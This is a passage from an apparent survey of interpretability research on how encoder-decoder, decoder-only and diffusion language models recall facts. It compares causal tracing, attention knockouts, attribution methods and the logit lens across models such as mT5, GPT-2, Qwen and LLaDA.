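| Description of Milan in the passage | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's official capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Famous in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Famous, with no country mentioned | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Italy's official capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Their first experiment examined copying. For a question about the capital of Iran, the passage contained "Tehran" in one run and "Rome" in the other. Farahani and Johansson copied states from the "Rome" run into the "Tehran" run and measured the change in

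Y = log( P(Rome) / P(Tehran) )

A rise in Y means the model has moved toward "Rome". Only the states of the object tokens, where the two passages differ, had much effect, while those of the subject and relation tokens had almost none. The object's states also seemed to change little in response to the surrounding words. The object tokens again had the most effect when the passages were documents retrieved by the search component instead of sentences built from templates.

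The second experiment was closer to ordinary causal tracing. The passage contained the wrong answer throughout the experiment, and the researchers added noise to its subject ("Iran") or to the words for the relation. The subject and the relation had nearly equal effects on whether Atlas copied the wrong answer. Restoring clean states in the early layers worked mainly at the subject and relation tokens, and in later layers the effect shifted toward the object tokens. Farahani and Johansson take this to mean that the model first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and then extracts the answer. If so, the examples about Sweden suggest that the evaluation is rough, since Atlas named Milan as the capital when given a passage that merely mentioned Milan and Sweden.

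MLP outputs had larger effects than attention outputs in the copying experiment, and freezing MLPs in the middle layers greatly reduced the influence of the object tokens. Farahani and Johansson suggest that the MLPs translate the object from the encoder's representation into the decoder's. The experiment shows only that the MLP outputs matter, so this is an interpretation. The key and value matrices of cross-attention already convert encoder states for the decoder, so a separate translation step may not be needed. MLPs also have larger effects than attention at the subject in GPT-2 XL, which has no separate encoder and decoder to translate between.

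Both encoder-decoder studies found the effect at particular input positions. In Atlas, it was at the object, where the answer appeared in the text. In mT5, the prompt did not contain the answer, and the effect was at the subject. The Atlas result shows that information specific to one input token can reach the decoder's output from that token's position, but it does not show whether an encoder can turn "France" into "Paris" using its own parameters.

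### How much decoder-only models differ

EuroLLM and XGLM are both decoder-only models, but only one of them had an early site. A difference between mT5 and a single decoder-only model is therefore weak evidence about architecture. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured this variation across 17 decoder-only models, using 100 facts for each.

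In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which was concentrated in a single layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The study included models that DeepSeek had built by further training Qwen or LLaMA models. Those based on Qwen behaved like Qwen, and the one based on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, so the difference seems to come from the original models.

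Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers. But their own freezing experiment gave a different result. They restored a clean state, froze either the attention or the MLP outputs of the most important layers to their corrupted values, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Loss after freezing attention | Loss after freezing MLPs |
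|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depended on MLPs about as much as LLaMA did. Choe and colleagues think that freezing failed to suppress attention because information can bypass a blocked layer. When they instead set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, blocking early attention in Qwen substantially reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top predictions. Not every model fitted the pattern. Blocking early attention also had a clear effect in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

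The conflict may have a simpler cause. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes the same combination in GPT-J, where restoring early attention had a strong effect but freezing attention changed little. It suggests that early attention puts the parts of a name together. In "Angela Merkel", attention has to carry "Angela" to the "Merkel" token before an MLP can retrieve facts about that person. Restoring the attention output supplies the complete name, so the model recovers the answer.

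The freezing experiment could easily miss this role. When the researcher restores the state of "Merkel", "Angela" remains noisy, so attention at "Merkel" can collect little clean information, and freezing it has little effect. But setting attention to zero in an otherwise clean run prevents the model from combining the parts of the name at all. On this account, early attention is necessary in Qwen but is not where the facts are stored. This would not explain why the effect is stronger in Qwen than in LLaMA, which also has to combine the parts of names.

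### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion models help separate the effect of bidirectional attention from the effect of an encoder that finishes before decoding begins. They have a single stack of layers without a causal mask, and they generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. The position that predicts the answer still reads the subject's state layer by layer, rather than from a finished encoder's output.

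*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two such models with decoder-only counterparts. It paired LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA 3 of the same size, and Dream with the Qwen 2.5 model its developers had started from. In all four models, the early site was in the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the subject's last token. In the diffusion models, estimating each MLP's influence from gradients and setting MLP outputs to zero both gave nearly the same ranking of layers as causal tracing.

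The site was much weaker in the diffusion models, though. Park and Jo expressed each indirect effect as a percentage of the total effect. For the facts on which each model was most confident, the peak was 86% in LLaMA compared with 31% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen compared with 53% in Dream. When they compared facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA reached between 18% and 57% of LLaMA's peak, and Dream between 41% and 72% of Qwen's. Lower confidence therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker site. Recall in the diffusion models seems to be spread over more layers and positions.

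LLaDA reads in both directions, but in this study its early site did not extend through the whole stack as mT5's did. This suggests that reading in both directions is not enough to produce the longer site, and makes the separate encoder a more likely explanation. Dream is a weaker test than LLaDA because it may have inherited its early site from Qwen.

A second study complicates this comparison. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise, which is closer to how the model was trained. Using windows of ten layers, they found two peaks at the subject tokens, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, only attention in the first layer had a large effect, about 23% of the total. They concluded that the later peak came from adding up many small contributions rather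 than from a second place of recall.

Small contributions also add up at the early peak, where no single MLP recovered more than about 3% but MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 78%. The single-layer test alone therefore does not separate the two peaks, though it does show how much the choice of window affects such a map. Fierro and colleagues used narrower windows of three layers for mT5, but these could also make many small effects look like one continuous site.

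Guo and colleagues also restricted which tokens the subject tokens could attend to in LLaDA's first attention layer. Attending only to the relation words preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while attending only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%. With "France's capital is", LLaDA can combine "France" and "capital" at the position of "France" before the early MLPs act. A decoder-only model cannot do this because the causal mask prevents "France" from attending to later tokens. An mT5 encoder could, but Fierro and colleagues' tracing results do not show whether it does.

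### More than one route to the answer

A successful restoration shows that a state is sufficient, given everything else in the corrupted run, but not that it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that testing necessity requires the reverse experiment, putting a corrupted state into a clean run. If both "France" and the sentinel in the encoder's input contain enough information to produce "Paris", restoring either one can bring the answer back, but damaging only one in a clean run might change nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against describing a component as the mechanism behind a behaviour when researchers have shown only that changing it changes the output.

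Causal tracing can also miss states that the model uses. If the model needs several damaged states together, restoring any one of them does little, and the map stays nearly blank. This could explain why tracing found no early site in XGLM. Its subject information might be spread over several tokens, or over more than the four layers that Fierro and colleagues restored at once.

The exact location can also change with the wording of the prompt. In an Eiffel Tower example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models store facts, tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings of the same fact. This is only one fact, but it suggests that averages over many prompts identify broad regions better than they identify single layers.

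Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked directly for alternative routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each. To find the earliest layer after which the subject needs no more processing, they first copied the subject's state at one layer to all higher layers. On average, this preserved the answer from layer 4.61 of 32 onward in LLaMA and from layer 7.97 of 36 onward in Qwen.

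They then tested which layers up to that point the model needed. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they bypassed some layers and filled them with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers. The remaining layers often had gaps between them, with a third of LLaMA's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipping at least one layer.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a different working set of layers for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. The search examined only some of the possible combinations, so other working sets may exist. The researchers do not know whether the models use the later sets in normal operation or only when an experiment forces them to.

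Given these results, an early site in decoder-only models does not necessarily mean that only early layers can recall the fact. Higher layers at the subject may also be able to, though recall normally does not require them. The late encoder layers of mT5 may have a similar ability and use it more often, because the decoder runs only after they have run.

Hochman and colleagues gave LLaMA the finished state of "Angela Merkel" in the higher layers but the states for Bill Gates in all the lower ones. The correct answer disappeared in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen. So for about half of the facts, the finished state was not enough when the earlier states were wrong.

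Interference from the Bill Gates states could explain some of these failures. But when the researchers gave the finished Merkel state to every layer, so that none of the subject's states came from the Gates prompt, LLaMA still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 63%. Some of those failures may have occurred because a finished state is unsuitable input for the lowest layers. The rest probably occurred because later tokens depend on information from earlier versions of the subject's state that the finished version no longer provides. Tokens inside mT5's encoder can also depend on earlier versions of each other's states, but its decoder cannot, because cross-attention gives it only the encoder's final states.

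## Blocking attention links, and what attention weights show

Causal tracing locates states that help restore an answer, but a state can contain useful information many layers before that information moves to the last token. Geva and colleagues therefore looked for the transfer itself, using attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another in a few chosen layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Attention is the only route between positions, so if the prediction depends on information from "France", blocking attention from the last token to "France" at the right layers should make "Paris" less likely.

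### How a knockout works

To stop "is" from attending to "France" at layer 20 of a decoder-only model, a researcher sets the attention score for this pair of tokens to minus infinity in every head of that layer, just as the causal mask does for later tokens.

The weight on "France" becomes zero, and softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. If a head gave "France" a weight of 0.7, "capital" 0.2 and the other tokens a total of 0.1, the block raises "capital" to 0.67 and the others to 0.33. The head's output loses the value from "France" and contains more than three times as much of everything else. Either change could lower the probability of "Paris", which matters for some of the results below.

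The damage is a relative change:

relative change = (P_blocked − P) / P

P is the normal probability of the answer. If "Paris" falls from 0.60 to 0.24, the relative change is −60%.

Unlike causal tracing, a knockout leaves the prompt and the state of "France" intact and only blocks the last token's access to that state. The two experiments can therefore have their largest effects at different layers without contradicting each other. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the subject's state helped most at layer 15. If the last token reads that state only at layer 30, a knockout at layer 15 will have little effect.

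Blocking attention in a single layer is rarely enough, because the last token can still attend to "France" one layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved this window through the model.

### The relation first, then the subject

Geva and colleagues ran the experiment on facts that the models complete correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J), such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Blocking the last token's attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. That order would make sense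 if the last token needs the relation to form a query that selects the right fact from the subject's state.

A gradient-based analysis gave the same order. It estimates how much each token's state at each layer contributes to the answer's score. The relation words mattered mainly in the first few layers, while the subject tokens remained relevant until about two thirds of the way through the model.

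To see which part of a long subject matters, the researchers then blocked all but one of its tokens in GPT-2. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token was the one left open, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if that token was blocked. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL also showed that the subject's last token was important.

The order of relation and subject held for every window size from 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect. The last token may collect the relation over several layers, or several layers may provide the same information, so that no single layer is essential. Wider windows caused larger drops, but they make it harder to tell which layer the last token reads from, and they disturb the model more.

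The size of the drops also needs some caution because, in both models, blocking the first token of the prompt does substantial damage whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token open, blocking the rest of the subject caused a drop of at most 40% instead of 60%, and blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J caused a drop of under 5% instead of about 20%. The first token therefore accounts for a good part of the measured damage. The two peaks remained, however, so the order of events does not depend on it.

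This may also explain an effect of word order. When the relation comes first, as in "The capital of France is", blocking attention to the relation harmed predictions more, and at nearly all layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first token, which in these prompts belongs to the relation. Blocking attention to the subject mattered at the same layers in both word orders.

### Blocking cross-attention in mT5

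Fierro and colleagues repeated the experiment on their three multilingual models. In XGLM and EuroLLM they blocked the last token's self-attention, as in GPT-2. In mT5 they blocked the cross-attention of the decoder's last token, so that it could no longer read certain encoder states. Their windows covered about 18% of the layers, the same share as in GPT-2 and GPT-J. (The paper describes the block as setting attention scores to zero. A score of zero before softmax would still leave some weight, so this presumably refers to the weights.)

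| Model | Layers | Window | Where the subject matters most | Where other tokens matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48 | 9 | middle to upper | before the subject |
| GPT-J | 28 | 5 | middle to upper | before the subject |
| XGLM | 32 | 6 | late | most in early layers, but up to the end |
| EuroLLM | 42 | 7 | late | two peaks, early and late |
| mT5 | 24 in the decoder | 4 | late | two peaks, early and late |

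The subject mattered in the late layers of all three models, and the curves were fairly similar across languages. In mT5, information from the subject reached the last token only after about decoder layer 15. The other tokens did not follow the strict order found in GPT-2 and GPT-J, since they still mattered when the subject did.

Since mT5's encoder states are available from the decoder's first layer, the delay must come from the decoder. The early peak for the other tokens is consistent with the decoder having to build a query from the relation before it can select the right information about France.

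This test does not distinguish mT5, which has a separate encoder, from the decoder-only models EuroLLM and XGLM. For the other tokens, mT5's curve is closer to EuroLLM's than XGLM's is.

The late peak for the other tokens is harder to interpret because they include not only the relation but also filler words, punctuation and, in mT5, the sentinel that marks the gap. Fierro and colleagues accept that the experiment alone cannot establish the relation's path. In XGLM and EuroLLM, some of the effect may come from the first token of the prompt, which would belong to the non-subject group whenever the subject comes later. The GPT models also showed a more spread-out effect when the subject came later. Leaving attention to the first token unblocked, as Geva and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference from GPT remains.

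### The last token and the sentinel

When Fierro and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to itself, the probability mT5 assigned to the answer fell considerably, while XGLM and EuroLLM hardly changed. The block probably applied to self-attention in mT5's decoder. The paper describes the blocked information as flowing through cross-attention, which cannot be quite right, because cross-attention reads only the encoder's tokens and the last token is in the decoder.

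Their explanation is that the last token's state records which sentinel the decoder is working on, and so which gap it should fill. They cite an appendix figure in which blocking the last token from the decoder's sentinel gives an almost identical curve. But unless the researchers have added a filler word, the last token is the sentinel, and the two blocks are the same experiment. The matching curves therefore add little support for the explanation.

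Another possible explanation for the damage in mT5 is that blocking attention to the sentinel gives the next sublayer an unusual input. The decoder usually has only two input tokens, so the block forces all the self-attention weight onto the start token, whereas a decoder-only model can redistribute the weight over the whole prompt. The residual stream still carries the sentinel's own state forward despite the block.

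A prompt with two gaps could distinguish between the explanations. If later layers use the self-attention output to identify which gap to fill, then copying that output from a run on the second sentinel into a run on the first should make mT5 produce the word for the second gap.

In a more informative test, shown in the same appendix figure, Fierro and colleagues blocked links between the encoder's sentinel and the other input tokens, and found that little information moved through them. Causal tracing had left open the possibility that the encoder gathers the answer at the sentinel and the decoder reads it from there. This result makes that route less likely, though the encoder could still use it as a backup.

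### Blocking a changing source and a fixed one

A drop when a late window is blocked is stronger evidence than no drop when an early one is blocked. Suppose that blocking attention to "France" in decoder layers 17 to 20 of mT5 stops the model from outputting "Paris". Layers 1 to 16 could still attend to "France", so the information they passed on was not enough. If blocking layers 3 to 6 changes nothing, those layers may not read "France", or they may read it and a later layer reads it again.

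Such repetition is especially easy in mT5, because the 20 decoder layers outside a four-layer window can still read the same state that the blocked layers would have read. In a decoder-only model, if blocking an early window does no damage, this may also be because the subject's state was not yet useful.

Blocking attention at some layers of a decoder-only model also removes the only chance to read the versions of the subject's state available at those layers. In mT5, every decoder layer reads the same version, so the unblocked layers can still read it. Even if blocking at the same relative depth did equal damage in both models, that would therefore not mean they depend equally on those layers.

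Blocking attention in every decoder layer before or after a chosen point would reduce this ambiguity. If mT5 still outputs "Paris" when decoder layers 1 to 12 cannot attend to "France", early attention to it is unnecessary. If mT5 also outputs "Paris" when only layers 13 to 24 are blocked, early attention can be sufficient. Both knockout studies blocked windows that left layers open on either side, so they cannot test this directly.

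Information can also bypass the blocked link. Geva and colleagues note that the last token may have received it in earlier layers. Another token may also have attended to the subject and passed the information on. This second route is impossible in a decoder-only model given "The capital of France is", because only the last token comes after "France". In mT5, "capital" or the encoder's sentinel could pass the information on. The decoder's start token can also attend to the encoder, and the last token can then attend to the start token. Knocking out cross-attention therefore tests only the last step of the direct route.

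### From attention weights to contributions

Knockouts are slow, since each combination of token set and layer window needs another run of the model. Attention weights need no extra runs, because the model already computes them. In an encoder-decoder, they form a table with one row for each output word and one column for each input word, which is easy to read as an explanation. However, a weight of 0.8 on "France" in the row for "Paris" does not by itself show that the model used "France".

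An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a weight of 0.8 adds almost nothing if that vector is close to zero. The weight on "France" applies to the encoder state at that position, which also contains information from other words, and the state at "capital" may contain a good deal about France.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method for both problems, which they call ALTI+. It begins by writing the output of an attention sublayer as a sum, with one vector for each token it reads and one for the residual stream. Each vector already includes the attention weight, the value and output matrices and the normalization. If y is the output and tⱼ is the part that comes from token j, then

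dⱼ = ‖y − tⱼ‖₁

contribution of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ), divided by the sum of this quantity over all parts

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. A part close to the output gets a large share, and a part gets no share if it is further from the output than a zero vector is.

The second step tracks mixing inside the encoder. Each encoder layer has a table of such contributions, and multiplying these tables together gives each input word's contribution to each final encoder state. ALTI+ then multiplies the cross-attention contributions by the resulting table.

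Say that cross-attention takes 80% from the state at "France" and 20% from the state at "capital", and that the encoder has mixed the words as follows:

| Final encoder state | From the word "France" | From "capital" | From other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| at "France" | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| at "capital" | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The word "France" then contributes 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%, and "capital" contributes 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%. The apparent strong preference for one word has almost disappeared. ALTI+ repeats this for every decoder layer and adds up the contributions along the paths, including those through words the decoder has already generated.

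The invented percentages are not extreme. Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to a German–English translation model with six encoder layers and to a multilingual one with twelve. On average, a word contributed 41% of the final encoder state at its own position in the first model and about 47% in the second, so more than half came from other words. In an mT5 knockout, blocking the position of "France" would therefore not remove all of the encoder's information about France, though mT5 may mix information between positions to a different degree.

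They also compared the maps with human word alignments, using 508 sentence pairs and the second-to-last decoder layer of the German–English model. The alignment error rate was 47.7% for raw attention weights and 38.8% for ALTI+'s contributions. This comparison covers only the first step, the contributions within one cross-attention sublayer, so the improvement does not come from tracking the encoder. Agreement with people also does not show that a map is faithful to the model, since a model may translate a word correctly by using words that a human annotator would not link to it.

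Their most useful finding for reading attention maps is that the token ending the source sentence often received a large weight in cross-attention but contributed almost nothing to the output. The more weight it got, the more the result depended on the decoder's own residual stream. The heads seem to put their weight on this token when there is nothing to take from the source.

This offers another way to read the knockout curves. If mT5's heads also attend by default to some token outside the subject, blocking that token would shift their attention to tokens with real content. That shift could damage the answer even though the blocked token carried no information about the fact. The damage from blocking the first token in GPT-2 and GPT-J could have a similar cause.

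ALTI+ leaves out the last step, in which the model turns a state into scores for words. It therefore gives one map of contributions for each prediction and cannot show whether "France" raised the score of "Paris" relative to "Lyon". Like causal tracing, it also cannot show whether a contribution from "France" contains the answer or only identifies the country.

### Cross-attention compared with interventions

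A more direct check is to compare attention weights with the effect of removing parts of the input. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* for three encoder-decoder models that transcribe speech, two of which also translate it between English and Italian. They hid random parts of a recording 20,000 times and measured how much the prediction of each output word changed. This produced a saliency map, which scores how much each part of the input matters. They made a second set of maps by setting random encoder states to zero.

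The second procedure resembles a knockout in every decoder layer. To get a similar effect in a decoder-only model, a researcher would have to erase the token's state at each layer separately, which would also disturb the later tokens that attend to it.

When averaged over heads and layers, cross-attention had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with the maps of the recording, depending on the model, language and task, and 0.52 to 0.75 with the maps of the encoder states. Papi and colleagues describe these figures as the percentage of relevance that attention captures, which is where the "half" in the title comes from. But a correlation must be squared to give the share of variance that one map explains in the other. That share is usually less than half, at about 24% to 40% for the recording and 27% to 56% for the encoder states.

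Most of the mismatch between attention and the saliency maps remains even when mixing in the encoder is excluded. Cross-attention acts directly on the encoder states, so if mixing were the main cause, attention should match the encoder-state maps almost perfectly. Using those maps raised the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.18. A correction for mixing alone, such as the second step of ALTI+, therefore could not remove most of the mismatch. The saliency maps are also estimates, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in them.

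In another test, the researchers deleted the parts of the recording that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A better map should cause errors sooner and so score higher. Cross-attention scored 41.2, moderately below the 52.9 for a saliency map reduced to the same time resolution. The full saliency map scored 91.3, but this isn't a fair comparison because it can pick out individual frequencies and cross-attention cannot.

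The correlations varied much more between layers than the averages suggest. In the first two decoder layers, correlations with either set of maps stayed below 0.24. They were much higher in later layers, and in the 12-layer decoder they rose sharply between layers 6 and 7. So these decoders also seem to read the most relevant information after the first few layers, which fits the late use of the subject in mT5. But transcription is a different task, and a low correlation does not prove that the early reads are unimportant.

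Individual heads were unreliable. In the smallest model, their correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.52, while the average over the heads of the last layer reached 0.59. A high weight on "France" in a single head is therefore probably the least reliable kind of evidence. Attention is appealing because it is fast to extract. Papi and colleagues needed minutes to extract the weights for a test set, but between one and eight days to compute the saliency maps of the recordings.

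### Forcing attention to follow a map

If a map of input and output words really describes how a model translates, it might help another model to do the same. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by computing such maps in a trained translation model and building them into the attention scores of a new, untrained one. They compared eight kinds of map, including the trained model's own attention weights, on translation into English from three languages. The table gives the change in BLEU for maps made from attention weights:

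| Where and how the map enters | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention, multiplied with the scores | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 |
| Encoder self-attention, replacing the scores | +14.3 | +17.4 | +19.4 |
| Cross-attention, multiplied with the scores | −0.2 | −7.2 | −14.5 |
| Cross-attention, replacing the scores | −10.1 | −10.4 | −27.1 |

The result is the opposite of what one might expect, since the maps link source words to target words and the model makes that link in cross-attention. Other kinds of map did somewhat better in cross-attention, but the largest gain there was 4.7 points.

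The large gains in the encoder may overstate how much better the new model had learned to translate. The researchers computed each map from the finished target sentence and also supplied it at test time, so the map could reveal something about the answer. The encoder can use such hints for the whole sentence at once. Random maps lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points, which shows that the content of the maps matters, but the useful content may be hints about the answer.

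Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the failure in cross-attention is a timing problem. The fifth row of the map belongs to the fifth word of the reference translation. If the new model words the translation differently, its fifth word may depend on another part of the source, but the map still directs attention to the old part and prevents the model from recovering. Their hypothesis seems plausible, though the timing problem would matter much less for "The capital of France is", where researchers examine a single output token.

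An attention map can be accurate for one output and harmful when imposed on another, so the experiment does not show that cross-attention weights describe a model badly. It does give a reason not to use a map as a guide to changing the model's output, for instance by forcing more attention onto the subject to correct a fact in mT5.

For factual recall, attention weights are more useful for choosing which links to block. Fierro and colleagues leave to future work what mT5's last token attends to when it receives information about the relation and the language. A researcher could block only the heads that put the most weight on "France" after decoder layer 15, and compare the effect with that of blocking an equal number of other heads. If the model stops predicting "Paris" only in the first case, the weights were a good guide to which links matter. A sentinel or sentence-final token that receives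 a large weight would need the same test before being counted as a source of the answer.

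## Reading intermediate states as words

Causal tracing and knockouts show that the subject's position matters, but not whether the state there contains "Paris" or merely identifies France. Translating the state into words is a more direct approach. In decoder-only models, researchers usually do this with the logit lens, which dates from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still includes it among the ways of reading internal states. Encoders need a different tool because no single residual stream connects them to the output.

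### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final step, normalization and multiplication by the vocabulary matrix W, to a state from an earlier layer:

scores after layer l = W · norm(hₗ)

When "Paris" scores highest after layer 30 of a 48-layer model, the model would output "Paris" if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens also works at other token positions and on the output of a single sublayer, since that output is one term in the same sum.

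Applying W to an intermediate state may not produce meaningful words, because a network could represent "Paris" by a different direction in each layer, and W would then fit only the last one. The residual stream makes this less likely. If layer 20 adds a vector that matches the "Paris" row of W, that vector directly raises the final score of "Paris" unless later layers cancel it.

According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of decoder-only models. Even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because layers represent the same feature differently (representational drift). The tuned lens therefore applies a learned correction to each layer's state before multiplying by W. A newer method, J-Lens, also maps the state into the final layer's space first.

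In mT5, the logit lens works in the decoder, where the last token's final state is again a sum of everything the layers have added. Each decoder layer multiplies the encoder states by its own value and output matrices before adding the result to the decoder's residual stream. The encoder could therefore represent "Paris" in a direction unrelated to the "Paris" row of W, and the decoder could still use it.

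### Facts in the subject's state

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token in GPT-2 and GPT-J. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark", none of which were in the prompt. To measure this over many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and removed common words and word fragments. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in the remaining text.

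The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at the subject's last token than at its first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. Little of this came from the embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of a subject's tokens gave a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, and even the best single token of each subject averaged only 19.3% and 28.6%.

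Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. To find its source, they set the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the subject's last token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Choe and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen and found a larger role for early attention. They also counted tokens close in meaning to a word in the reference text, so the difference between Qwen and GPT is probably not just due to wording.

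But a related word is not necessarily a correct fact about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attributes rate shows that a state contains information related to the subject, but it may overstate how much specific knowledge the state holds.

The rate may also rise partly because later states are easier to read with the lens. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is approximate, especially in early layers. They doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The MLP experiment supports their view, since it compares readings at the same layer.

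### How attention picks out one fact

In "France's capital is", the causal mask prevents "capital" from influencing the enriched state of "France", so the model has to extract the relevant fact from that state at the last token. To find when this happens, Geva and colleagues applied W to each sublayer's output at the last token. They counted an extraction event whenever the top-ranked word was the model's final answer.

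In GPT-2, at least one attention sublayer produced such an event for 68.2% of the facts, and at least one MLP did for 31.3%. The attention events occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had hurt predictions the most. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the share of facts with an attention event fell to 30.2%.

Attention does more than pass on the subject's most prominent word. At the layers where attention ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was 999.5. A few extreme cases could inflate that average, but it suggests that the answer is often far from the top before extraction. Enrichment is still necessary. Giving later attention layers the subject's states from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

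Attention heads also seem to store some of the factual knowledge. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embedding of each subject token by a head's value and output matrices and converted the result into words. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the right answer was among the top ten words for at least one head and subject token. These heads could supply a fact even if the MLPs had not written it into the subject's state. The test is approximate because heads in the running model receive enriched states, not bare embeddings.

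### Adding up partial answers

Under the top-1 criterion, almost a third of GPT-2's correct answers have no attention extraction event. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) proposes an explanation that does not require one, in which several components each raise the right answer's score a little and the answer ranks first only when the model adds their contributions together.

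Their method, direct logit attribution, follows from the residual stream. If w is the row of W for "Italy", and we treat the final normalization as a fixed scaling, the score of "Italy" is

w · h_L = w · h₀ + w · s₀ + w · f₀ + … + w · s_L₋₁ + w · f_L₋₁

Each term is the direct contribution of one sublayer. An attention output is a sum over heads and over the tokens they attend to, so Chughtai and colleagues could also split a head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject tokens and the part that comes from the relation tokens.

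They studied mainly Pythia-2.8B, a decoder-only model, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads draw on the subject and raise words related to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw on the relation and raise the names of many countries. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
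| Head reading the subject | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Head reading the relation | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither head ranks "Italy" first, so a search for extraction events would miss both, but together they produce the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times that from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. Mixed heads draw substantially on both. Subject heads extract much the same facts whatever the question, so one of them promotes "basketball" even when the question is what country Michael Jordan is from. When the question is about a country's capital, relation heads promote largely the same list of cities for every country. The MLPs at the last token also promote the whole category of possible answers without favouring the correct one.

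Much of the selection may happen through addition, with the relation narrowing down the type of answer and the subject making particular candidates more likely. This differs from the account in which the last token uses the relation to query the subject for one fact, but the two are compatible, since the relation can also affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. Relation heads could also explain some of the extraction events that remained in GPT-2 when the last token could not attend to the subject.

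The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They saw similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but studied these models only briefly. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Direct logit attribution misses any component that helps only by changing what later layers do. For example, it misses the early MLPs that enrich the subject, because they write at a different position.

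### Extraction in the three multilingual models

Fierro and colleagues used the same top-1 criterion to search for extraction events in mT5, XGLM and EuroLLM. In mT5, they also examined cross-attention, separately from self-attention and the MLPs.

| Model | Where extraction events mostly occur |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | attention in the upper layers |
| XGLM and EuroLLM | MLPs in most languages, attention in English |
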